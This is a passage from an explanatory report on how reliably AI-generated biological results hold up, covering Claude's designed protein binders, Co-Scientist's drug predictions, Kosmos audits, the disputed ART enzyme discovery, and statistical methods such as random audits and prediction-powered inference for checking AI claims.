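Many of the 354 binders share a backbone, the protein's underlying shape, so they are not all independent successes. For example, eight of the 12 TNFα binders have the same backbone. When Shanehsazzadeh counted only the best-ranked sequence from each of the 809 backbones, 200 (24.7%) bound.

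### Other campaigns

The next table sets these results beside other campaigns. Unless it says otherwise, success means detectable binding.

| Campaign | Designs that passed | Targets with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, small proteins | 354 of 1,320 (27%) | 14 of 15 |
| BindCraft, small proteins | 60 of 156 (38%) | 12 of 12 |
| Latent-X, small proteins | 10% to 64%, with 30 to 100 tested per target | All |
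| Chai-2, antibodies | 16% of at most 1,040 | Half of 52 |
| mBER, antibodies | Up to 38% in a filtered set, from over 1 million designs | 45% of 145 |
| BoltzGen, small antibodies, nanomolar binding only | 15 or fewer tested per target | 6 of 9 |
| Six Adaptyv competitions, small proteins | 141 of 1,495 (9%) | 6 of 6 |

*Latent-X* (2025) is a company's report on its own model. *mBER* describes an open-source system for designing antibodies, which succeeded on 45% of targets with an average of more than 2,000 designs per target. Chai-2 succeeded on half of its targets with 20 designs or fewer for each, but the two results are hard to compare directly because the targets were different and mBER's team screened whole libraries at once.

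BindCraft's higher rate doesn't show that it designs better than Claude, which used versions of BindCraft among its tools. Both campaigns tried BBF-14, an artificial protein, and BindCraft's developers found six binders in 11 designs while Claude found three in 90. The two campaigns' easiest targets also differed. Outside users may also get worse results than a program's developers. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* applied the unmodified program to shorter molecules than it was built for. BindCraft produced good binders for the cancer protein MDM2 and one site on another protein, but no detectable binders for the PD-1/PD-L1 pair.

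The competitions are a fairer comparison because Adaptyv measured both Claude's designs and the human entrants' designs. Many of the human entrants also used AI tools.

| Target | Claude | Competition entries |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
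| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

With each target weighted equally, Claude's hit rate averaged 28% and the entrants' 11%. Adaptyv says Claude beat the entrants' hit rates in all of Adaptyv's competitions, by more than threefold on 15-PGDH. But Claude and the entrants each had only one binder on 15-PGDH, and Shanehsazzadeh found no statistically significant difference on that target or on EGFR.

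Claude also had help that the original entrants lacked, because its reading list included results from four of the six competitions. The entrants' skills and budgets varied. TREM2 may also be an easy target with current tools. An automated workflow from another group got nine binders from ten designs against it, about the same success rate as the ten top-ranked designs in each of Claude's three campaigns.

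### How well scores predict which designs will bind

In early campaigns, researchers tested tens of thousands of designs to find a few binders. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, from 2023, describes a campaign with about 80,000 designs, some filtered with AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction model. Researchers now test dozens of designs per campaign and usually choose them with such models.

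The broadest evidence on these scores is *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, Overath and colleagues' meta-analysis of 3,766 tested designs for 15 targets. The researchers ran every design through several predictors and compared more than 200 features. The best single score was ipSAE calculated with AlphaFold3, which had 1.4 times the average precision of ipAE, an older measure of the expected error where the two proteins meet.

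Average precision is found by going down the ranking, noting at each binder what share of the designs so far are binders, and taking the mean of those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the overall hit rate. Shanehsazzadeh used 3,532 of the same designs, 11% of which were binders, to choose Claude's ranking score. Averaged over targets, AlphaFold3's ipSAE had an average precision of 0.55, and a combination of three newer predictors had 0.66.

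The same kind of score performed worse on Claude's own designs, at 0.52 compared with 0.31 expected by chance, partly because Claude had already discarded everything that scored badly and the remaining scores were close together. Seven predictors that Claude had not used for ranking did slightly better on these designs, at 0.57. Some of the designs may have scored well because of quirks in the three predictors Claude optimized against, but the difference is too small to tell.

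Even a modestly predictive score is useful for deciding what to test first. Across the 41 lists from the three main campaigns, which Claude ranked largely by score, 49% of its first choices bound, compared with 44% of its top five, 39% of its top ten and 28% of all 30. Its rankings performed about as well as the score alone, so Claude's judgment added nothing measurable.

The scores were much less useful for predicting which targets would fail. Designs for the three least successful targets had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, compared with 0.72 for two successful targets. The scores were also poor predictors of how tightly a design would bind, with a correlation of only 0.16 between score and binding strength among the designs that bound.

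High confidence in a protein's predicted shape doesn't show that the protein will have any function. *Evaluating zero-shot prediction of protein design success by AlphaFold, ESMFold, and ProteinMPNN* examined 614 designed proteins that only had to fold as intended. Even so, many failures had better confidence scores than the successes.

In a more extreme example, LoPrete and Jeremić designed variants of a natural protein that binds rare-earth metals. In a panel chosen partly for confidence in the predicted structure, 15 of 90 designs bound terbium. In a panel designed and chosen with a model trained on binding measurements, 80 of 96 did, although the structure predictor was least confident about their structures.

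The comparison exaggerates the weakness of confidence scores, because the panels came from different generators. The successful panel stayed closer to proteins already known to work, and its model was trained on about 2,500 proteins measured in the company's laboratory, many of them variants of the same protein. Even within a panel, however, no confidence score reliably separated binders from failures. One that worked well in the best panel was close to chance in the other two. As with the random forest on the HIV compounds, a model trained on results from the same kind of test ranked candidates better than general-purpose scores did.

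*ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared predictors on an older collection of designs that researchers had tested without any AlphaFold filter. It kept the 1% of designs that each predictor scored highest for each target. No predictor was best for every target, and different predictors found largely different binders. Requiring several predictors to agree would therefore discard most of the true binders, while taking the top choices of each would find more. A laboratory that can run very few tests may still prefer designs on which the predictors agree, but it should expect to miss many binders.

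Liu and colleagues also warn that optimizing designs against one predictor may produce sequences that score well but have no biological meaning, and that these sequences may also score well on a related predictor. The second half of their own benchmark counts a design as successful if it passes a computer filter, with no laboratory test. RFdiffusion-3, for example, produced 751 successes in 24 hours for one target, but an overseer should not treat that number as a validation rate.

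*Beyond Structure and Affinity* reanalyzed two competitions, one on EGFR with 603 designs and one on immune cells with 11,984, to find sequence features that structural scores don't capture. A low tendency to aggregate was the most reliable feature and was associated with success in both. Several other features had opposite effects in the two competitions. In the immune-cell data, adding filters based on these features raised the hit rate from 13.8% to 38.6%.

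That is a large gain, but the researchers found it in data whose outcomes they already knew. Some features reversed direction between just two competitions, so a filter built on one set of results could easily make the next set worse. An overseer should test the filter on part of a new batch before using it to reject designs.

### How many designs to order for a target

If each design has the same chance p of binding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n designs binds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many designs are needed for a 95% chance of at least one binder.

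| Share of designs that bind | Designs needed | Example from the Claude campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | TREM2 |
| 27% | 10 | All targets together |
| 11% | 26 | EGFR |
| 3.3% | 89 | BBF-14 |

Ten designs may not be enough for a given target, despite the overall success rate of 27%, because the successes were concentrated on easy targets. If every design in Claude's 41 lists had had the same 28% chance of binding, about 81% of the lists would have had a binder in their top five, and virtually all would have had one among their 30 designs. In fact, 27 lists (66%) had one in the top five and 36 (88%) had one at all.

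It is usually better to order designs in batches than all at once. Suppose that designs bind 40% of the time for half of all targets and 2% of the time for the rest, and nobody knows in advance which kind a target is. The first design has a 21% chance of binding. If the first five all fail, the target is probably a hard one, and the chance for the next design drops to about 5%. The laboratory can then move to another target, try a different design program, or decide that this target is important enough for a hundred more tests. Ordering 30 designs at the start would have used 25 more tests before anyone made that choice. If each round takes weeks and the designs are cheap, one large order can still be better.

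The first batch should include different backbones, since variants of one backbone tend to fail together. The number of designs to order also depends on how tightly the overseer needs them to bind. Only 7% of Claude's designs bound more tightly than 10 nanomolar, so an overseer who needs one of these can expect to order about 43 designs for a typical target and more for a hard one.

A run of failures doesn't prove that a target can't be bound. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports nine binders among 89 designs for GM2A, a protein involved in a rare nerve disease, after an earlier campaign had found none. The new program may well be better, but the difference could also be partly luck. If each design has a 10% chance of binding, a batch of 15 will contain no binder about a fifth of the time.

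### Compounds chosen by computer

Most drugs are small molecules rather than proteins. For small molecules, the AI system usually selects compounds from a catalog, and each selection is a claim that the compound will act on a given target. Success rates are generally lower than for designed proteins, but the two are hard to compare directly because a designer can shape a protein to fit its target, while a catalog may contain no suitable compound.

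In 2024 Atomwise published results from 318 screening projects that used its neural network, AtomNet, most of them with academic laboratories. In the company's 22 internal projects, about 6.7% of the tested compounds were active in dose-response tests, but 91% of the projects found at least one active compound. As with proteins, testing hundreds of candidates per target can produce a high success rate per target even when the rate per compound is low. Atomwise was evaluating its own product, so it's unclear whether other groups would do as well.

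In CACHE, a series of public challenges, independent laboratories test compounds selected by competing teams. The first challenge targeted a site on LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. No compound was known to bind there. Twenty-three teams picked 1,955 compounds, and 73 of them (3.7%) bound in the first assay. After a second round with related compounds and an assay that used a different method, the organizers recognized only seven distinct hits, all weak, or about a tenth of the number from the first assay.

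**How the number tested affects the measured hit rate.** Many virtual screens test only a few dozen compounds, which makes their hit rates unreliable. If 10% of a model's choices are active, a laboratory that tests 40 will usually find between one and eight active compounds, a measured rate of 2.5% to 20%. If it tests 400, the measured rate will usually be between 7% and 13%. A company that tests 40 compounds for each of several targets can easily get a very high hit rate for one target by chance and advertise that result.

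Brian Shoichet's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, used docking simulations to rank 1.7 billion molecules against a beta-lactamase and tested 1,521 of them, compared with 44 in an earlier screen of a smaller library. When the researchers drew random subsets from the 1,521 results, the hit rate varied widely among samples of a few dozen and stabilized only with several hundred. The larger screen's hit rate was also about twice that of the earlier one, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the earlier screen tested so few molecules.

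Testing more compounds can also lower the rate, because the extra tests go to lower-ranked candidates, as in Claude's lists. Two teams using the same model could therefore report very different rates if one tests ten compounds and the other tests a thousand. A fair comparison uses equal numbers of top-ranked candidates for the same target.

### From binding to a working drug

A protein that binds its target may attach to a part that doesn't matter, or fail to work inside a living cell. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* (Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues, 2026) describes Bits to Binders, a competition that tested function from the start. Its 28 teams designed small proteins to recognize CD20, a marker on lymphoma cells. The organizers built each design into a receptor on human immune cells, then looked for cells that multiplied more when they met cancer cells carrying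 CD20.

Of 12,000 designs, 707 (5.9%) passed. The best team succeeded with 159 of 414 designs (38.4%) and the worst with two of 343 (0.6%). The teams had ranked their designs by promise, but no team's ranking had a significant positive correlation with success, and for two teams the lower-ranked designs did significantly better. Scores that help predict binding may predict cell behavior poorly.

The organizers then tested ten of the strongest designs one at a time.

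| Test | Designs that passed, of ten |
|---|---|
| Cells multiplied in response to the target | 7 |
| Cells produced immune signals | 7 |
| Cells killed cancer cells specifically because of the target | 4 |
| Isolated design measurably bound the target | 3 |

So three of the ten were false hits. Kosonocky and colleagues consider 707 an upper bound, and weaker hits were probably false more often than these ten.

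The last row is more surprising because four designs that worked in cells showed no measurable binding on their own. They may have needed the rest of the receptor to fold properly, or the cells may have responded to something other than CD20. A laboratory that filtered designs by the binding test would have thrown out four of the seven that made cells multiply, and two of those four also killed cancer cells specifically. The best-binding design of the ten bound hundreds of times more weakly than the antibody fragment used for comparison, yet it killed cancer cells about as selectively. Very tight binding can exhaust these immune cells, so the tightest binder isn't necessarily the best candidate.

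Some binders have passed more practical tests. Pacesa and colleagues used BindCraft's designs to reduce the binding of patients' antibodies to a birch allergen, weaken a bacterial toxin's effect on cells, and steer a virus used in gene therapy toward chosen cells. These results don't show how often designed binders have such effects, because the researchers tried only selected designs.

Shanehsazzadeh did not test Claude's designs for biological activity or determine their structures in the laboratory. Adaptyv lists what a design would still need before it could become a medicine: a stable form that a factory can make, the right effect in cells, tests in more realistic models of human tissue, and evidence of safety and benefit in animals and people. Anthropic points out that small designed proteins are also not yet a standard type of drug. Even a very tight binder may therefore have to be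 redesigned as an antibody or another familiar format, and the new version would need its own tests.

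## How often AI-generated biological hypotheses hold up

Laboratories ran the same kind of test on 1,320 proteins designed by Claude, so they could report a single validation rate. Hypotheses such as "this cancer drug will reduce scarring in the liver" are harder to score because each needs its own experiment, often in specially grown cells. As a result, the best-known studies have tested only a few.

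A hypothesis can also succeed only in part. A drug may kill one line of cancer cells at a low dose, barely affect another, and harm healthy cells at a dose in between. The people who decide whether that counts as a success often helped to build the AI system. They usually pick the hypotheses to test as well, so a validation rate reflects their judgment as much as the system's performance. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) say that they consider large-scale experimental validation infeasible and that expert scientists set the priorities for all of their laboratory work.

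### Co-Scientist's drug predictions

The best-known test of Co-Scientist, Google's system for generating hypotheses, concerns liver fibrosis, a buildup of scar tissue. Gary Peltz of Stanford University, a coauthor of the paper, asked it for ways to treat fibrosis by targeting epigenetic changes, which switch genes on or off without altering the DNA sequence. Experts selected three of its top-ranked targets, and the laboratory tested a drug for each on organoids, small clusters of human liver cells. Two of the three drugs reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. According to Google DeepMind (2026), Peltz also picked two drugs himself because they were prominent in the fibrosis literature, and neither helped.

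This is weak evidence that Co-Scientist picks better drugs than an expert. If two of the five drugs worked and Co-Scientist chose its three at random, it would still pick both working drugs 30% of the time.

The other drugs in the same experiment are a better comparison. In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested 25 drugs and describe five as effective. Two were Co-Scientist's picks, and researchers already knew that the other three worked. If those three are left out, both successes would be among Co-Scientist's picks by chance only 1.3% of the time. With the 14 drugs in an earlier preprint, the figure is about 5%. Both calculations assume that the laboratory had equally good reasons to expect the other drugs to work, which may not be true.

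Guan and colleagues measured how a signal that promotes fibrosis changes the way cells package their DNA. The cancer drug vorinostat, one of the two successes, reduced these changes by 91%. This is the study's most quoted figure, and it is easy to misread. The changes can contribute to scarring, but reducing them by 91% doesn't imply 91% less scar tissue, even in a dish.

Gottweis and colleagues also tested drugs for acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The next table puts these tests beside the liver study.

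| What Co-Scientist proposed | How people chose what to test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for leukemia | Oncologists picked 5 from its top 30 | 3 of 5 reduced the survival of leukemia cells |
| Leukemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence | Experts reviewed its list and selected the top 3 | 1 of 3 did so |
| Leukemia drug combinations | 7 of its proposals | Mostly stronger together in one cell line, mixed in another |
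| Drugs for liver fibrosis | Experts selected 3 top-ranked targets | 2 of 3 reduced fibrosis |

The first row shows how little a few chosen tests reveal about a whole list. Three of the 30 candidates are known to have passed and two to have failed, so the success rate for the list could be anywhere from 10%, if all the untested candidates would fail, to 93%, if they would all pass. The 30 were the top results of a search across 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer.

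KIRA6, the successful leukemia drug in the second row, is a good example of a result that is a matter of degree. A common measure of potency is the concentration that halves cell survival, so a lower concentration means a stronger effect.

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 that halves survival |
|---|---|
| Leukemia line KG-1a | 10 nanomolar |
| Leukemia line NOMO-1 | 144 nanomolar |
| Non-leukemia control line | 180 nanomolar |
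| Leukemia line HL-60 | 870 nanomolar |
| Leukemia line MOLM-13 | 1,750 nanomolar |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold gap in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a and the control cells, which could make it possible to kill that type of cancer cell while sparing others. But the control cells were more sensitive to the drug than two of the four leukemia lines were. An overseer who required a drug to be clearly more toxic to at least half of the leukemia lines than to the control cells would count KIRA6 as a failure, and the success rate would drop from one in three to zero. The other two drugs, already counted as failures, had little effect on MOLM-13 cells, but KIRA6 was also least effective against that line.

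Binimetinib, one of the three successes in the first row, worked against some leukemia cells at a concentration of just 2 nanomolar. A clinical trial had already found limited benefit from the drug alone in heavily treated patients whose leukemia had returned. Nobody has tested Co-Scientist's suggestion to use it earlier in treatment. Binimetinib therefore counts as a success only for killing leukemia cells in a dish, not for helping people with leukemia.

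In another test, microbiologists gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked it to explain how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread among many species of bacteria. They had already worked out the answer but had not yet published it. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis, which took two days to produce, was the one they had confirmed, that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts. An advantage of this design is that nobody could choose a convenient experiment after seeing the hypothesis. However, the test covered only one question, and people who know the answer can include helpful hints without meaning to.

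Gottweis and colleagues had much more data from checks that were easier to run, but those add little evidence about whether the hypotheses hold up. They used an automated tournament to rate hypotheses for 203 research goals, and the ratings rose as their system, Co-Scientist, spent longer on a problem. For 11 of the goals, experts ranked the output of four AI systems from best (1) to worst (4). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this is only slightly better than the 2.5 each system would average if all four were equally good.

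### Robin and Kosmos

Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also analyzes experimental results and uses them to propose the next experiments, though people still do the laboratory work. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the system to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells behind the retina clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do so. One, a laboratory compound called Y-27632, worked in cultured cells. After another round, Robin suggested ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which also worked.

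Y-27632 and ripasudil block the same enzyme, so the second success was partly a consequence of the first. They are two hits if we count drugs, but only one if we count ideas about the disease. Neither count shows whether ripasudil slows the loss of sight. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses from both Robin and Co-Scientist as largely straightforward claims of the form "this drug will work for that". Such claims are unusually easy to test, so their success rate may not carry over to claims about how a disease works.

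Kosmos, a later system by some of the same researchers, takes a dataset and a research goal, spends hours analyzing data and reading papers, and writes a whole report that cites code or a publication for each statement. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had outside scientists check 102 statements from three of these reports.

| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
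| Findings from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The overall accuracy of 79.4% depends on the mix of statements. A report with more routine statements about the data would score higher even if its interpretations were no better. Interpretations are the least accurate category, and an overseer most needs to check them because they contain most of what is new. The sample includes only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 80%.

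Errors can also accumulate. If a conclusion rests on three data analyses and two findings from the literature, and their errors are independent, all five are right only about 42% of the time. A conclusion can still be true when one of its supports is wrong, but the report hasn't shown that it is. The scientists judged accuracy by checking statements against data and papers, not by running new experiments.

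### An audit of three Kosmos hypotheses

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) compared each of three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated about radiation with the results of random choices. For example, if Kosmos proposes five genes as predictors of an outcome, the test is to draw 10,000 random sets of five genes from the same data and count how many predict the outcome equally well. The expression levels of many genes rise and fall together, so a random set often seems to predict the outcome well.

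| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through the protein p53 | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 breast cancer lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | 16 breast cancer lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% |
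| A 12-gene score predicts the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Ranked 61.3% of pairs of patients correctly | 1.7% |

Nusrat and Nusrat treat the claims about OGT and CDO1 as one hypothesis. They conclude that Kosmos made one well-supported discovery (CDO1), one uncertain one (the 12-gene score) and one false one (p53). That is one success in three hypotheses, or one in four claims if OGT is counted separately.

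The verdict on p53 is too strong. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect rank correlation in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and no result from these data could have been significant at the 5% level. Kosmos had no good grounds for presenting the link as a discovery, but the link remains untested.

Their verdict on CDO1 is probably too generous. With roughly 20,000 human genes, 0.39% is about 78, so dozens of genes would match or beat CDO1 in this dataset. This matters because Kosmos found CDO1 by analyzing the same 16 cell lines that the audit used, rather than picking the gene before seeing the data. A strong correlation found by searching thousands of genes will usually survive a comparison with genes picked at random, whether or not it would appear in new cells. Kosmos also drew on the literature, which is some reason to take CDO1 more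 seriously than the other 77. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that independent data or experiments would be a better test.

The evidence for the prostate score is mixed. The score ranked patients better than 98% of random 12-gene scores did, but 37% of the random scores had at least as large a hazard ratio, which measures how much the risk of recurrence rises with each unit of the score. The ranking is probably the fairer comparison, because the hazard ratio also depends on how widely a score varies among patients. Even so, the score may only reflect how fast a tumor's cells are dividing, which many other sets of genes would also show.

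This kind of audit costs almost nothing compared with a laboratory experiment, and it would have filtered out the p53 and OGT claims before anyone grew cells to test them. To verify the claims that pass, an overseer needs data that the AI system hasn't searched.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first finding from its new biology laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The company had asked Claude to search a large DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, identified 3,500 candidate systems and kept 20 for closer study.

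One agent found a long series of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic named the new system ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases", and its scientists began studying it in the laboratory.

Within days, other biologists disputed the discovery. The argument mixed several questions that an overseer should consider separately, because each requires different evidence to answer.

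The repeats described in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* are almost certainly real. Anyone can look for them in the DNA, and Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that infected bacteria produce large amounts of RNA from them. The strongest confirmation came from a critic, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, who said that his team had known about the repeats for more than a year. Two groups that find the same pattern are unlikely to both be wrong. But Anthropic's larger claim is that the reverse transcriptase, the repeats and a neighboring gene work together, and its researchers haven't yet shown that the enzyme is active.

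*Is it new?* Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but says that it knows of no published work describing the whole system. Mestre's team had studied these enzymes for four years and called them "jumbotrons", but had not published. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) collects these statements. They are compatible, because the system can be new to the literature but already familiar to specialists, which a literature search would not reveal.

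Mestre's team had also shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on it. Anthropic denies this, saying that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. Yoon and colleagues point to logs in which Claude finds the repeats by reading the DNA directly. The logs support Anthropic's account, but a model could in principle notice a pattern more readily because of something it had learned, and no public evidence settles the matter.

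If an AI system finds something because it has already seen the answer, the success is weak evidence that its next 20 leads will hold up. The same concern applies to any test in which an AI system rediscovers a known result.

Nobody knows what the cluster of genes and repeats does, and Anthropic has said so from the start. Feng Zhang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who reviewed the work for the company, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and worth further study. Others were less impressed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that spotting an odd cluster like this is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out its function. An overseer can accept that the pattern exists and still have no reason to fund a gene-editing project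 based on it.

The search narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20, and Anthropic has announced one. The other 19 may not have been followed up yet, may have proved uninteresting, or may already be known to specialists. The success rate could therefore be one in 20 or much higher. Even if each lead had only a 5% chance of being a real and unusual system, a list of 20 would have a 64% chance of containing at least one.

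AI companies, like university press offices, seldom announce searches that find nothing, and AI makes it easier to run many searches. Anthropic published more numbers for the ART search than most announcements contain. To calculate a validation rate from them, an overseer would also need to know what happened to all 20 leads and have a list of the other searches.

### When a predicted function is wrong

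AI systems can also predict what an enzyme does, but past results give clear reason for caution. In 2023, researchers published a model that predicts an enzyme's function from its sequence. They applied it to about 450 proteins of unknown function in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, tested three of its predictions in the laboratory and reported that all three were right.

De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues, who had spent years working on such proteins, then checked the whole list and described the results in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions for uncharacterized proteins* (2025). For 135 of the proteins, the predicted function was already in a public database, so the prediction wasn't new. For another 148, the model had repeated the same highly specific functions, up to 12 times each, although a bacterium seldom needs so many enzymes for one narrow task.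 Some predictions made no biological sense. For example, the model assigned one protein a step in making mycothiol, which *E. coli* doesn't produce.

One of the three laboratory successes was also doubtful. The model had predicted that a protein called YciO does the same job as a related enzyme, TsaC, and the test detected that activity. But the activity was about 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's, and earlier genetic experiments had indicated that YciO can't do TsaC's job in a living cell. Detecting a weak reaction in a tube therefore doesn't establish that this is YciO's function in the cell.

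All three of the tested predictions were validated, but well over half of the entries on the list had visible problems. Finding those problems took no new experiments, but it did take people who knew the subject. Such review is slow, brings little recognition and doesn't scale with the number of predictions. Parts of it could be automated, however. A program can check whether a prediction is already in the database or whether the same function appears 12 times, and an overseer should run such checks before paying for any experiment.

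### What two successes in three can support

The liver result, two successes in three, is compatible with almost any success rate, since the usual 95% interval runs from 9% to 99%. If the true rate were 9%, a laboratory testing three drugs would get two or more successes only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99%, the laboratory would get two or fewer about as rarely.

Combining the liver drugs with the eight single drugs for leukemia gives six successes in 11, or 55%, with an interval of 23% to 83%. This rate mixes different diseases and standards of success, and it covers only drugs that Co-Scientist ranked highly and experts then approved. It is not a reliable guide to the rest of Co-Scientist's output, or to newer versions built on better models.

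The estimate is rough but good enough for some decisions. Suppose, as before, that acting on a true claim gains 10 and acting on a false one loses 30. A claim with a 55% chance of being true is then too doubtful to act on without a test, but a perfect test of it is worth 5.5, not far from the maximum of 7.5. Such claims are therefore good candidates for a cheap first experiment.

Selective publication makes even the lower end of the interval less reliable. Suppose 20 groups each test three hypotheses from a system whose hypotheses are true only 10% of the time. There is a 43% chance that at least one group will see two or more successes, and that group is the most likely to publish.

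More tests would narrow the interval, but they would not show how much the AI system contributed without also testing drugs chosen another way. Many drugs harm leukemia cells at a high enough dose, so three successes in five may or may not be better than an oncologist would manage alone. If 60% of an AI system's picks work and 30% of the comparison drugs do, a laboratory needs to test about 42 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Peltz's experiment tested three AI picks and two comparison drugs.

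## Random audits: measuring how reliable the source is

Even a thousand tests of hypotheses that experts picked as promising would show only how often such hypotheses are true. Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 claims, 200 about well-studied genes and 800 about obscure ones. The claims about well-studied genes look more promising, so the laboratory tests 50 of those, and 45 hold up. If 80% of the claims about obscure genes are true, about 82% of the whole list is true. If only 10% of them are true, the figure for the whole list is about 26%. The laboratory would see the same 45 successes in either case, and testing the other 150 claims about well-studied genes wouldn't help it tell the two cases apart.

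To learn about the whole list, the laboratory has to test some claims chosen at random. In a random audit, every claim has a known, nonzero probability of being selected.

### What a random sample shows

Suppose the laboratory draws 50 claims at random, and 40 hold up. The best estimate is that 80% of the list is true, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The two limits are the values of p that solve

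difference between 80% and p = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / 50)

With the earlier stakes, a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, acting on untested claims is worthwhile only if more than 75% of them are true. That figure lies inside the interval, so 50 tests can't show whether it is. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many tests, and even if 160 of 200 claims held up, the interval would run from 74% to 85%, which still includes 75%. Fifty tests give about as precise an estimate for a list of a million claims as for a list of 1,000.

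If every sampled claim holds up, the upper limit on the share of false claims is about 3 divided by the number of tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 60 tests without a failure, up to about 5% of the list could still be false, since a random sample of 60 from a list with 5% false claims would contain no false ones 4.6% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure.

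These figures assume that the test never errs. If it passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a source whose claims were all true would also produce about 40 passes in 50. An overseer who knows the test's error rates can correct for them:

share of claims that are true = (pass rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If 31 of 50 claims pass this test, the corrected estimate is 76% instead of 62%. The correction also makes the interval a third wider.

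Some sampled claims will be too vague to test, and replacing them with easier ones would bring back the bias that random selection removes. In *Kosmos* (2025), when an expert marked an AI-generated statement as "unsure", the researchers checked whether the statement itself was at fault. If it was, they clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. If 40 of 50 claims hold up, five fail and five remain untestable, the overseer can report an accuracy between 80% and 90%, depending on how many of the untestable claims are correct.

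### Sampling some groups more heavily

Stratified sampling divides the list of claims into groups, by field or by score, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 claims have high scores and 95% of those are true, while 50% of the other 4,000 are true, so 77% are true overall. The table shows the margin of error from 100 tests.

| Method | Tests of high-scoring claims | Tests of other claims | 95% margin, in percentage points |
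|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 60 | about 40 | 8.2 |
| Groups sampled in proportion to size | 60 | 40 | 7.0 |
| More tests where results vary more | 40 | 60 | 6.5 |

A simple random sample would need about 160 tests to reach the last row's precision. A group split evenly between true and false claims needs more tests than one in which nearly every claim is true. The best number of tests for a group is proportional to its size multiplied by √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of its claims that are true. The overseer has to guess p from scores or a small first round of tests. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

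With unequal sampling, the share of tested claims that hold up is a biased estimate of the source's reliability. In the last row, about 38 high-scoring claims and 30 others would hold up, which is 68% of the sample rather than 77%. The overseer can correct this by weighting each result by one divided by the claim's probability of selection. Each tested high-scoring claim then represents 150 claims and each of the others about 67, which brings the estimate back to 77%.

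A group whose errors do more damage should get more tests. If a false high-scoring claim does three times as much damage as a false claim in the other group, the best split of 100 tests for estimating total damage is about 66 for high-scoring claims and 34 for the others.

### Correcting an AI judge with a few real tests

An AI judge could give a verdict on all 10,000 claims for far less than the cost of testing them, but its approval rate may be badly off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small random sample of real tests to measure the judge's bias and subtract it:

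estimate = judge's approval rate on the whole list − (judge's approval rate on the tested claims − share of tested claims that held up)

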